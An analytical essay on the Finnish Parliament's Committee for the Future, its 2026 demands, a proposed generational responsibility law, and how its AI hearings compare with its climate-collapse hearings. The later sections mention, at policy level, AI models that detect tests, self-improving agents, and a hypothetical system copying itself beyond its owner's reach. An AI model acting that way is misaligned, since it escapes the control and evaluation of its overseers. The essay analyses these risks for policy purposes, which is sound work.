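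The Committee adopted most of this criticism. It wrote that the futures in part 1 look like those of the state and its authorities, which could make it hard to see tipping points and the collapse of ecosystems, epidemics, volcanic eruptions, tidal waves and solar storms. The government had interpreted these as wild cards, "somewhat detached" from its real foresight. Even the effects of radical technology on society might fall outside the scope of that foresight.

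This diagnosis is convincing. Ministries follow other governments, markets and laws, all of which have people in charge who can be studied, persuaded or deterred, whereas nobody controls a solar storm. Finland also has a national risk assessment, which deals with emergencies such as epidemics, but that doesn't explain why a broad view of the next 20 years should make so little use of such work.

The Committee proposed assessing probabilities and the effects of the drivers more systematically, so that the main analysis could include events with unpredictable timing. Assessing the probabilities is difficult, however. The government stresses that no scenario will come true as written. If every outlook were equally likely and independent of the others, each scenario would have about a one in 268 million chance, which is too small to be useful.

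Probabilities for particular events would be far more helpful. Officials could estimate the chance that an epidemic will kill 10,000 people in Finland before 2045, or that a solar storm will cut off electricity for a week. Experts disagree too much about uncontrollable AI for a single figure to mean much, but even a wide range of estimates would help readers judge whether the singularity card is closer in seriousness to an epidemic or to the gorillas.

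### The eight demands

Parliament's letter to the government, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026), contains the position adopted on 27 May. The demands follow the Committee's draft almost word for word. In substance, the government must:

1. continue to produce two reports per electoral term but reverse their order, so that the broad analysis with scenarios is ready about a year before an election and the report on a chosen theme comes at the start of the term
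2. use dialogues with civil society to assess the questions in the report from the viewpoint of everyday life
3. raise preparedness for the challenges of change that AI creates, and for tolerating uncertainty and continuous multiple crises in general
4. look actively, across sectors, for opportunities that support renewal after crises and new kinds of business
5. secure Finland's competitiveness in skills, the use of new technology and sustainable growth based on innovation
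6. take account of the adaptation that various ecological crises require, in food supply and other critical functions, and keep working to solve those crises
7. promote the participation and inclusion of children and young people
8. advance a "generational responsibility law" that would strengthen the rights of future generations.

The numbered demands do not include the Committee's criticisms about probabilities and wild cards. These criticisms remain in its reasoning, so Parliament formally agrees with them, but the government's yearly follow-up covers the demands. The officials who write the next broad analysis could therefore leave out probabilities again without having to explain why.

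This omission is surprising, because in the previous term the Committee had demanded scenarios written by civil servants and got them. It could similarly have added a ninth item asking for probabilities and a full treatment of at least the five most serious wild cards.

### What the third demand requires

Only the third demand mentions AI, and it includes no deadline, measure or responsible ministry. It uses the word *muutoshaasteet*, roughly "challenges of change", for what AI will create. That could cover a graduate who cannot find a first job, a flood of forged videos before an election, or a system that nobody can switch off. The second half of the sentence is broader still and covers uncertainty and crises of every kind, which Finland should learn to tolerate.

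The government could cite almost any activity as compliance with this demand, such as a training course for officials, a cybersecurity exercise or a new AI strategy, and nobody could show that it had failed. The first demand is much easier to check because it requires the broad analysis to be ready a year before an election.

The reasoning behind the third demand narrows it a little. The Committee for the Future expected rapid technological change to bring unprecedented productivity growth, risks to social peace and a new division between those who gain and those who are left out. It also observed that a fierce geopolitical race makes it hard to reach international agreements that limit the risks. It recommended promoting AI that helps to prevent ecological crises and increases well-being around the world, rather than asking the government to help overcome this obstacle, for instance by pressing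 for such agreements through the EU.

The sentence also concerns preparedness and tolerance, not prevention. That approach is sensible for changes Finland cannot stop, such as the spread of AI through the economy, and for crises from which the country can recover. It suits irreversible harm poorly, because prevention matters most when there may be nothing left to recover.

A more useful demand could have been short. Parliament could have told the Prime Minister's Office to report by the end of 2026 which vital services depend on a single AI supplier, and how long each could operate without it. It could also have asked the office who in Finland would act on a warning that a powerful model had become dangerous. Officials might answer these questions late, but it would be hard for them to claim they had answered if they hadn't.

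Compromise may explain some of the vagueness. The Committee has not held a vote in 32 years, according to its vice-chair, Timo Harakka, and members from eight parties agreed on this reply. But the same members also agreed on a firm timetable for the reports and on a new kind of law, so unanimity did not prevent them from being specific on those points. On AI, they seem to have agreed that something serious was happening but not on what the government should do about it.

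### A law on responsibility to future generations

The eighth demand, for legislation, is more ambitious. The Committee first suggested considering such a law in a 2024 opinion, and in spring 2026 an expert group appointed by the Ministry of Education and Culture also called for one. Parliament gives three reasons for the law: to restore young people's weakened faith in the future, to support people in starting families, and to strengthen the fundamental rights of future generations, while taking account of other species and the limits of the planet.

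The idea has support outside Finland. The UN adopted a declaration on future generations in September 2024, and the European Commission published a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. The case for a law is that elections and budgets push politicians towards problems that are visible now, and people not yet born cannot vote against decisions that harm them. A legal duty would protect their interests even when the politicians in power had other priorities.

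Experts told the Committee for the Future that the details would be difficult. Law normally divides rights and duties among people who exist, so it is unclear what a right held by people not yet born would mean in practice. It is also unclear when a "future generation" begins, and future people will disagree about what they want. The experts thought future people's interests should count but not automatically take priority, since a government should not impose unreasonable hardship on anyone alive today for the sake of people in the future.

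Experts disagreed about how strict the law should be. Under a light framework, ministries might add a sentence about future generations to every bill without changing anything else. A strict one might leave a single authority or court to decide what people in 2100 would want, and its answer could be one-sided. Some experts therefore preferred a flexible law that gave Parliament a role in supervision.

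The law's effect on irreversible harm would depend largely on which decisions it covered. If it only required officials to assess the long-term effects of Finnish bills, it could help with a mining permit system or a pension reform. It would do little about a foreign company's AI model or a new pathogen, because no Finnish bill would have caused the danger. The drafters could partly address this by requiring each government to report on threats that might permanently reduce the choices open to later generations, wherever those threats come from. This would also make tipping points and the singularity card part of regular government business.

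### The debate of 27 May

Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026) records nine speakers in the plenary debate, which lasted about an hour. When Aino-Kaisa Pekonen of the Left Alliance remarked on how few MPs had come to discuss the future, Harakka called out that quality replaces quantity.

Anna Kontula, the Committee's chair, presented the reply. She repeated the wish for probabilities and said politicians needed to know what each future would mean for families, workers, people not yet born and other species. Her main message was that crises had become normal, so societies would have to repair the damage from one shock while responding to the next. On AI, she mentioned inequality, an unsettled labour market and hostile influence, and said preparation was urgent.

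Prime Minister Petteri Orpo supported the new order of the two reports. He said such a fresh analysis would have been very valuable when he led the last coalition talks, and that parties could also use it in their election programmes. He was more cautious about the generational responsibility law, calling it "at least worth examining". He thought the need for it was obvious, but that it would take resources and would not be simple, so the first step could be a study.

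Parliament's eighth demand was for the government to advance the law, and a study falls short of that because the government could examine the idea until the election without drafting a bill. Harakka announced that all the political groups on the Committee were preparing a joint bill of their own. They can introduce it as MPs, even though the Committee cannot bring its own matters to the plenary. To support the case, he cited a national survey of young people, in which the share who were optimistic about their own future had fallen from 80% to 61%. About half were now pessimistic about the future of the world, up from just over a quarter in 2021.

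Krista Mikkonen of the Greens said that when the Committee asked ministries what they had done about Parliament's previous positions on the future, some did not know these existed. This is a bad sign for the third demand in particular. It is a general appeal for preparedness, so a ministry that overlooks it will not miss a deadline that somebody might notice, as it would with a precise instruction.

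The speakers who discussed technology were mostly hopeful. Ville Kaunisto of the National Coalition compared AI to the car, which came before seat belts, driving licences and safer windows. The comparison, like the Committee's 2021 advice to tolerate mistakes, gives no guidance on an accident that happens once and affects everyone. Eeva-Johanna Eloranta, a Social Democrat, took a more political view and asked who controls the data and owns the algorithms. She thought technology policy had also become a matter of security and democracy.

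Harakka defended the Committee's broad remit. He said that setting up a digital or AI committee, as other parliaments have done, was like responding to the industrial revolution with a committee on the combustion engine. He and Ville Vähämäki of the Finns Party also praised the new survey of radical technologies, published that morning. Vähämäki recommended it for choosing where a small country should concentrate its efforts.

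Kontula gave the gravest warning of the debate in a second speech, made in a personal capacity. She said that even if everything went as well as possible, people alive today would leave their descendants a more hostile environment than humanity may ever have faced, and that it would last for hundreds of years. She found hope in the buds that trees carry through the winter. Her warning concerned only the environment, and nobody in the debate mentioned pandemics, engineered pathogens or AI beyond human control. Parliament then approved the Committee's proposal.

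### Part 2 and the timing problem

When the Committee for the Future replied to part 1 of the report, it expected part 2 at the end of the spring session of 2026. The government chooses the theme of part 2, but neither the Committee in its reply nor any speaker on 27 May named it.

Even on that schedule, part 2 would come less than a year before the April 2027 election. The Committee would need the autumn to hear experts and write another reply, and most of the resulting work would fall to the next government, which would not have chosen the theme. The first demand should prevent this in later terms, because a coalition would agree on a theme during its negotiations, report on it early and have about three years to carry out its own proposals.

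The new order could leave the report out of date on fast-moving subjects. The expert workshops for part 1 began in March 2024, more than two years before Parliament voted on the reply. If the broad analysis is ready a year before an election and guides the next government for four years, its chapter on AI could be five years old by the end of that government's term. The government plans to keep the 26 drivers up to date on a digital platform, with at least one ministry responsible for each. For AI, those updates may matter more to ministers than the report itself, but Parliament is not scheduled to vote on them.

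## The 2026 hearings on AI and on climate collapse compared

The Committee for the Future chose themes for its reply to the Report on the Future that included the threats and opportunities of AI and the long-term effects of an ecological crisis. It held hearings on both within a few weeks in early 2026 and set out its conclusions in the same document. The two hearings are unusually easy to compare because the members, occasion and purpose were the same.

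The members asked for a set of worst cases on climate but no comparable set on AI. On climate, they asked an expert to describe three forms of collapse, then asked others what each would do to Finland's food supply and health care. On AI, they asked how it might influence people's thinking, what would follow from the spread of autonomous agents, and whether young people would still find work.

### Persuasive chatbots and missing first jobs

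At the first AI hearing, on 25 February, the Committee heard Juhani Eronen of the National Cyber Security Centre, Heidi Hanhijärvi of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, and Anna-Mari Wallenberg of the University of Helsinki, according to Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026). The National Emergency Supply Agency and CRITICAL, a research project on young people's critical reading, each sent a written statement. Hanna Smith of the University of Vaasa and Panu Moilanen of the University of Jyväskylä spoke two days later, according to the minutes by Tulevaisuusvaliokunta.

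The Committee for the Future summarised this evidence mostly without naming the speakers. Much of it concerned deception. Forged pictures and recordings are becoming cheaper to make and require less skill. Someone who wants to bury a subject can also do so without forgeries, by publishing a flood of repetitive or empty text, often called "AI slop", that makes useful information harder to find. False signals could also confuse the authorities about what is happening in a crisis.

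Experts were just as worried about persuasion. Research had found that even a short conversation with a chatbot can lead a voter to switch candidates, especially if the chatbot is polite. "Large behavioural models", which predict how groups of people will react, could help a campaign automate such conversations. The campaign could also use the traces people leave online to tailor each message to one person's preferences, and such messages would be particularly hard to notice or resist. No technical obstacle prevents a company from giving its customer service bot the same skills.

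The experts also described defences. AI can help detect disinformation early, map the networks that spread it and support a response. Clear labels could identify machine-generated content. One expert suggested that persuasive bots might nudge people towards choices that benefit them or the public. This defence is risky because a government that got used to persuading citizens this way would have the tool the other experts feared.

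The experts described real harms to democracy, but in the Committee's account nobody considered how long they might last. Voters can remove a government that won one election by manipulation, unless it keeps winning elections the same way. Optimism about AI can't explain this omission, because the members acknowledged that the evidence on influence had focused on threats and included few benevolent uses.

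On jobs, an expert reported that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in the United States. There was no such fall in Finland or Denmark, possibly because Finnish companies had been slower to adopt AI. Beginners have traditionally learned a profession by doing its routine work, and the expert worried that if AI does that work, they may never get the experience they need to check what it produces. The expert recommended teaching students to evaluate and direct AI, and asked companies and public employers to develop new ways of learning on the job.

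The members also discussed the "Engels' pause", a period of the industrial revolution when British workers' pay lagged behind their productivity and unrest grew. Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), an opinion by the Employment and Equality Committee, supports part of this concern. It reports that the number of office and customer service workers in Finland fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2022, while the number of specialists grew by almost a third. Routine office work was therefore under pressure before generative AI was in wide use.

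### A supplier fails in 2035

AI agents are systems that can act with some independence, for example by filling in a citizen's application and sending it to the right office. Experts told the Committee for the Future that developers should consider carefully how much independence, memory and access to other systems an agent needs. They also asked who would be liable if an agent made a bad decision on its own, since it could be the company that made the AI, the company that built it into a service, or the user.

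One expert organisation described how far this might have gone by 2035. AI would be a long production chain, running from data and training through cloud services and coding agents into the critical systems of companies and public authorities. A failure at any point could spread through the whole chain. Dominance by a few large suppliers would add a "monoculture risk", because a fault, update or business decision at one of them could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes in several sectors at once.

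One precedent is the faulty update from a single security company, CrowdStrike, that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. A failure that stopped power, payments and hospitals together could be a national catastrophe. The organisation expected failures to do more physical damage as AI took control of more machinery, so it recommended spending more on society's general ability to recover, as well as on the security of individual systems.

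The same scenario included AI systems that improve themselves. Coding agents would write, test and develop working software, partly without direct human control. Some of these systems would provide services while others attacked them, and the two sides would race to improve. By 2026, agents were already writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

Lacking direct control of a system is different from losing control of it. An engineer who lets an agent work overnight doesn't directly control each line of code, but can read the result in the morning and delete it. Control is lost when nobody can stop the system or undo what it has done. The scenario could lead there, particularly if defenders had to let their systems act faster than people could check them, but the Committee's summary doesn't describe the race going that far. The only permanent loss in the scenario was a loss of competitiveness,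 as the organisation thought the main uncertainty was whether the transition would be orderly or some actors would fall behind permanently.

It also saw some room for Finland to act, because Finland and the EU could use 6G and other telecommunications technology to influence whether AI runs on centralised platforms or closer to the sensors and machines that use it. Running AI closer to these devices would reduce dependence on distant cloud services, but only if designers built in security and supervision from the start.

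### Three collapses, requested in advance

The committee held the climate hearing because the experts complained in autumn 2025 that the government gave too little weight to ecological tipping points. The members therefore asked how environmental crises might change everyday life in Finland over the next 25 to 50 years. In Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 4/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes of 18 February, this part of the hearing is titled "effects of an eco-catastrophe".

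The main witness was Janne Hukkinen, an emeritus professor of environmental policy at the University of Helsinki. The Committee had asked him to describe ecological crises, and he provided three scenarios.

In the first, the world warms by more than 4 °C. Finland warms faster than the average, most of all in winter, and has more storms, ice storms, heatwaves and droughts. Daily life gradually becomes easier to disrupt, without a single moment of disaster.

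In the second scenario, the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica melt and break up. Hukkinen considered the most severe rapid collapse very unlikely within 50 years, and instead examined a sudden sea level rise of one to two metres. He called this moderate, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expects a rise of about 15 to 30 centimetres by 2050.

The third scenario concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water towards Greenland. There the water cools and sinks, which keeps the currents moving. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the surface water, so it sinks less readily, and the currents may slow or stop. Finland might then become much colder or have extreme swings in weather, depending on how far the rest of the planet had warmed.

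Experts on food and health then worked out what each scenario would mean. The table gives the main effects from the Committee's account.

| Scenario | Food | Health | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warming above 4 °C | Several serious national disruptions possible by 2050; transport chains cut for weeks | Heat illness among older people; more infections from water and ticks | Power cuts of up to several weeks in sparsely populated areas |
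| Loss of ice sheets | Much as above, with extra costs for storage and transport | Polluted drinking water, mould, strain from long evacuations | Small coastal communities empty; inland cities may grow; more people move to Finland |
| Collapse of the AMOC | Seed crops almost disappear from central Finland | Long power cuts disrupt laboratories and vaccine supplies; fewer diseases from ticks | No separate forecast |

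The AMOC scenario is the most serious for food. Farmers in the south could probably still grow old crop varieties suited to short summers, and some cattle could live on grass. Imports could not replace the lost harvests, because the same climate changes might also damage farming elsewhere, for instance by disrupting the monsoon. Finland would have to make more of its food artificially. Factories can produce protein fairly easily, but most dietary energy comes from carbohydrates, and producing enough of those quickly might be impossible. The Committee's account comes close to describing a famine, but it gives no estimate of how many people Finland could feed.

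Hukkinen gave no quantitative risk estimates for his scenarios. He stressed that the effects were very uncertain and that he had only identified changes that could overturn the conditions of everyday life. He also assumed, pessimistically, that environmental policy would lag behind the changes and that new technology would not solve the problem. The scenarios describe what Finland might have to cope with, but they can't be used to decide which of the three deserves the most money.

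### From the Atlantic to the bean field

The second round of the climate hearing took place on 11 March. The written statement by Minna Kaljonen, a research professor at the Finnish Environment Institute, shows how the round worked. Kaljonen (2026), in *Kirjallinen asiantuntijalausunto*, agreed that the new ways of producing food Hukkinen had recommended were important, but warned that they might depend on a lot of energy and concentrate control of food production. She also recommended growing and processing more peas and beans in Finland.

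One of Kaljonen's reasons was that Finland was only 54% self-sufficient in legumes, yet people ate only about 3% of the broad beans that Finnish farmers grew. Food companies also had to buy ingredients abroad because no domestic industry made them. Ammonia for nitrogen fertiliser still came partly from Russia, although farmers could replace some of it with recycled manure and with crops that take nitrogen from the air. She proposed moving public subsidies towards plant protein and suggested guaranteeing schoolchildren half an hour for lunch.

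Within three weeks, the hearings moved from the collapse of an ocean current to practical matters such as the processing of broad beans. The Committee for the Future listed the lack of bean processing among the problems to solve, alongside proposals that hospitals have enough space for pandemic conditions and that health services be able to adapt to rapid, large-scale immigration. Some of these proposals would not matter much in a catastrophe, but the method gave members something to act on even though nobody had told them how likely a collapse was.

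The AI hearings had no such second round. The organisation behind the 2035 scenario described failures that could spread through several sectors, but there is no sign that the Committee then asked a hospital director or a power company how they would cope.

### Two sets of conclusions

The Committee's strongest statement about irreversible harm is in its conclusions on the environment. The members wrote that the most treacherous problem in foresight was not knowing when the world was crossing a tipping point. Anyone who waits for scientific proof will be too late, because the change will already have happened. They asked for better monitoring of nature and for a clearer idea of what would happen if the systems that provide food, clean water and health care began to fail.

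They also accepted that Finland might have to prepare for a warmer climate followed by a colder one if the AMOC collapsed. A crop suited to one period might then fail in the next. They devoted a separate conclusion to food security.

Other committees had encouraged this concern. In its opinion, available in Swedish from Eduskunta, the Environment Committee cited an assessment that humanity had exceeded seven of nine planetary boundaries, making irreversible and abrupt changes more likely. The committee also thought a weakening of the AMOC could have catastrophic consequences.

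The conclusions on AI are about change more than damage. The members compared AI to the internet, but expected its effects to appear faster. They noted that in some companies one person with generative AI could already do the work of several, that criminals were using AI, and that recommendation algorithms could distort users' understanding of reality and undermine democracy. They expected AI's greatest long-term effects to come from connecting it to other technology. They also thought many of the current problems would soon give way to new ones, which is a good reason to look further ahead.

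Two phrases go beyond this. The first, "risks threatening social peace", seems to refer to the kind of unrest the members had discussed in connection with the Engels' pause. In the second, the members mention a geopolitical race that hinders agreements limiting risks. Countries don't usually need a treaty to deal with slow wage growth, so the members evidently had something more dangerous in mind, but they didn't say what it was.

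The members settled the text on 22 April. According to Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 19/2026 vp* (2026), the draft demand on AI asked the government to prepare better for "threats" from AI. The members unanimously replaced that word with "challenges of change", the vague term that Parliament later adopted. At the same meeting, they unanimously strengthened the demand on ecological crises. The draft had asked the government to take account of the need to adapt, and they added that it must also keep working to solve the crises.

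The minutes give no reasons for either edit. The new term on AI may have been meant to include changes in working life that are not threats, but it made a weak demand weaker. The language on climate also became milder in one respect, as "eco-catastrophe" in the hearing became "eco-crisis" in the reply. But the scenarios behind the word remained in the text, so readers can still see how bad the members thought the crisis might get.

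### Extinction, takeover and loss of control

The Committee for the Future's reply does not mention human extinction, an AI takeover or an AI system that nobody can stop, either as a witness's opinion or as the Committee's own. The self-improving systems in the 2035 scenario come closest. Human-level AI appears once, in a discussion of productivity, where the Audit Committee reports its experts' view that a machine able to do any human mental task would have wider effects than electricity.

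The members also listed examples of the government's wild cards, including the break-up of Russia, an ice age in Europe and the end of the World Wide Web. They did not mention the superintelligence that tries to take control of its rivals. A witness may have raised this danger in a written statement or during the discussion, but the members did not include it in their summary, which does warn about overly persuasive customer service.

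The climate material also omits human extinction and any estimate of deaths. The omission of extinction is less surprising here than in the AI material, because few climate scientists consider it a likely result even of 4 °C of warming. On climate, however, the members considered the loss of most of a country's crops and repeatedly discussed irreversible changes. On AI, the worst event they described in any detail was a supplier's failure, and they did not ask whether any of the damage might be permanent.

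### Why the hearings differed

The choice of experts explains much of the difference between the hearings. Officials responsible for cyber security and analysts of hybrid threats mostly study what hostile people do with technology. Judging by their jobs, none of the five speakers at the two AI hearings in February worked mainly on the control of advanced AI. They answered the questions they received, so it would be unfair to blame them.

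But the Committee chose both the questions and the experts. Experts had criticised the government's treatment of radical technology and wild cards in much the same way as its treatment of tipping points. The members responded to the criticism about tipping points by asking for three scenarios of collapse, but on technology they held hearings on influence, agents and jobs. The choice of experts explains what the members heard, but not why they were so much more curious about the worst case for climate than for technology.

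A second possible explanation is the difference in evidence. Climate scientists have long records of temperature, ice and ocean currents. Arctic experts told the Committee that the region had warmed 2.5 to 4 times as fast as the rest of the planet in recent decades, and that the Arctic Ocean might be free of ice in summer as early as the 2030s. Each step from melting ice to a failed harvest in central Finland has a physical explanation. Researchers can't measure how close an AI takeover is in the same way, and they disagree about whether one could happen.

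This explains why a climate scenario is easier to write and to believe, but it does not show that the Committee considered only likely events. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and the Committee was looking only 25 to 50 years ahead. It also accepted Hukkinen's scenarios without numbers. Since the Committee did not need a reliable probability to consider climate collapse, it would be inconsistent to require one for AI.

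Finland's size doesn't explain much either. According to the Eduskunta record, Anna Kontula said in the plenary debate that a small country has limited power over its future, but that the Committee wanted Finland to use all the room for manoeuvre it had. Her point applies to both subjects. Finland produces roughly a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and could not save the AMOC on its own, so the members asked how the country could adapt.

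Adaptation is harder to imagine for the most extreme AI risks. Finland can store grain for a cold decade, but no stockpile would help people who had permanently lost control of their society. A small country has to rely on preventing such a loss, mainly through the EU and international agreements. The members thought such agreements were hard to reach, which may have made the subject seem fruitless to them.

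### What other authorities already cover

The last explanation is that other bodies are responsible for emergencies. The Ministry of the Interior coordinates Finland's national risk assessment, which covers sudden events in Finland that would force the authorities to take exceptional measures. EU civil protection rules require member states to assess such risks and send the Commission a summary every three years. Several ministries and agencies contribute to Finland's assessment, and they have the staff and confidential information to plan for a pandemic or a power grid failure. A committee of MPs with a staff of four would add little by repeating their work.

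In foresight work on cyber security, Karlamaa (2026) also lists the development of AI among 15 factors of change, alongside quantum technology, supply chains and the position of technology giants, in *Tulevaisuuteen varautuminen kyberturvallisuuden skenaariot 2035*. Karlamaa describes continuing foresight work as a precondition for assessing cyber threats. In February 2026 the Commerce Committee was preparing to hear officials and business groups on proposals to simplify the EU's rules on AI, according to Eduskunta's *Asiakohtainen asiantuntijasuunnitelma* (2026).

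The Committee for the Future sometimes leaves security to others. In October 2025 it could have given an opinion on the government's internal security report but decided to take no action, as Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 35/2025 vp* (2025) shows. At the same meeting it asked the Ministry of Finance for more information about the use of AI in preparing the budget.

This division of labour makes sense for sudden emergencies, but in the climate hearing the members still discussed power cuts, polluted water and epidemics, which other authorities also handle. They asked how several slow changes could combine over decades, which those authorities might miss. Humans could lose control of AI in a similar way, as companies and ministries hand over one task after another until nobody knows how to take them back. A committee that looks 25 years ahead is well suited to examining that danger, unlike an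 assessment of sudden events.

### For and against the emphasis on everyday AI

There is a good case for what the Committee did. Disinformation and fraud were already harming people, Finland has a hostile neighbour with experience of both, and a parliamentary election was due in April 2027. Teachers, employers and officials could act on much of the advice straight away. Preparing for a large supplier to fail would also help, whatever caused the failure. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its AI is better protected against a bad update, a trade dispute and a system that its operators can no longer control.

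Experts do disagree about more extreme risks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by about 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. A Finnish committee could not have settled that dispute in two mornings, and trying to might have crowded out discussion of the harms that most citizens were likely to notice first.

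But the Committee could have examined the danger without settling the dispute, as it did with the AMOC. The second edition of the same international report came out on 3 February 2026, three weeks before the first AI hearing. It covered loss of control and the use of AI to develop biological weapons as well as manipulation and effects on jobs, so the Committee could readily have set a broader agenda. The report had been prepared for the AI summit in Delhi, and Timo Harakka, who had just returned from the summit, told the members about his trip at the first hearing.

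The report also warned that some models can detect tests, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find before release. This weakens the case for waiting until the evidence is clear. The members had seen the same problem with climate tipping points and concluded that waiting for proof meant acting too late. They did not apply that reasoning to AI, though they wrote in the same document that its abilities were changing from month to month.

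The committee needed the method it had used on climate. It could have asked one researcher for three AI scenarios over 25 years, such as a system that copies itself beyond its owner's reach, an engineered epidemic planned with a model's help, and a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. In a second round, the Cyber Security Centre could have explained how it would notice the self-copying system, health officials how they would contain the epidemic, and constitutional lawyers which safeguards would survive such a government. Some of their answers might have been reassuring.
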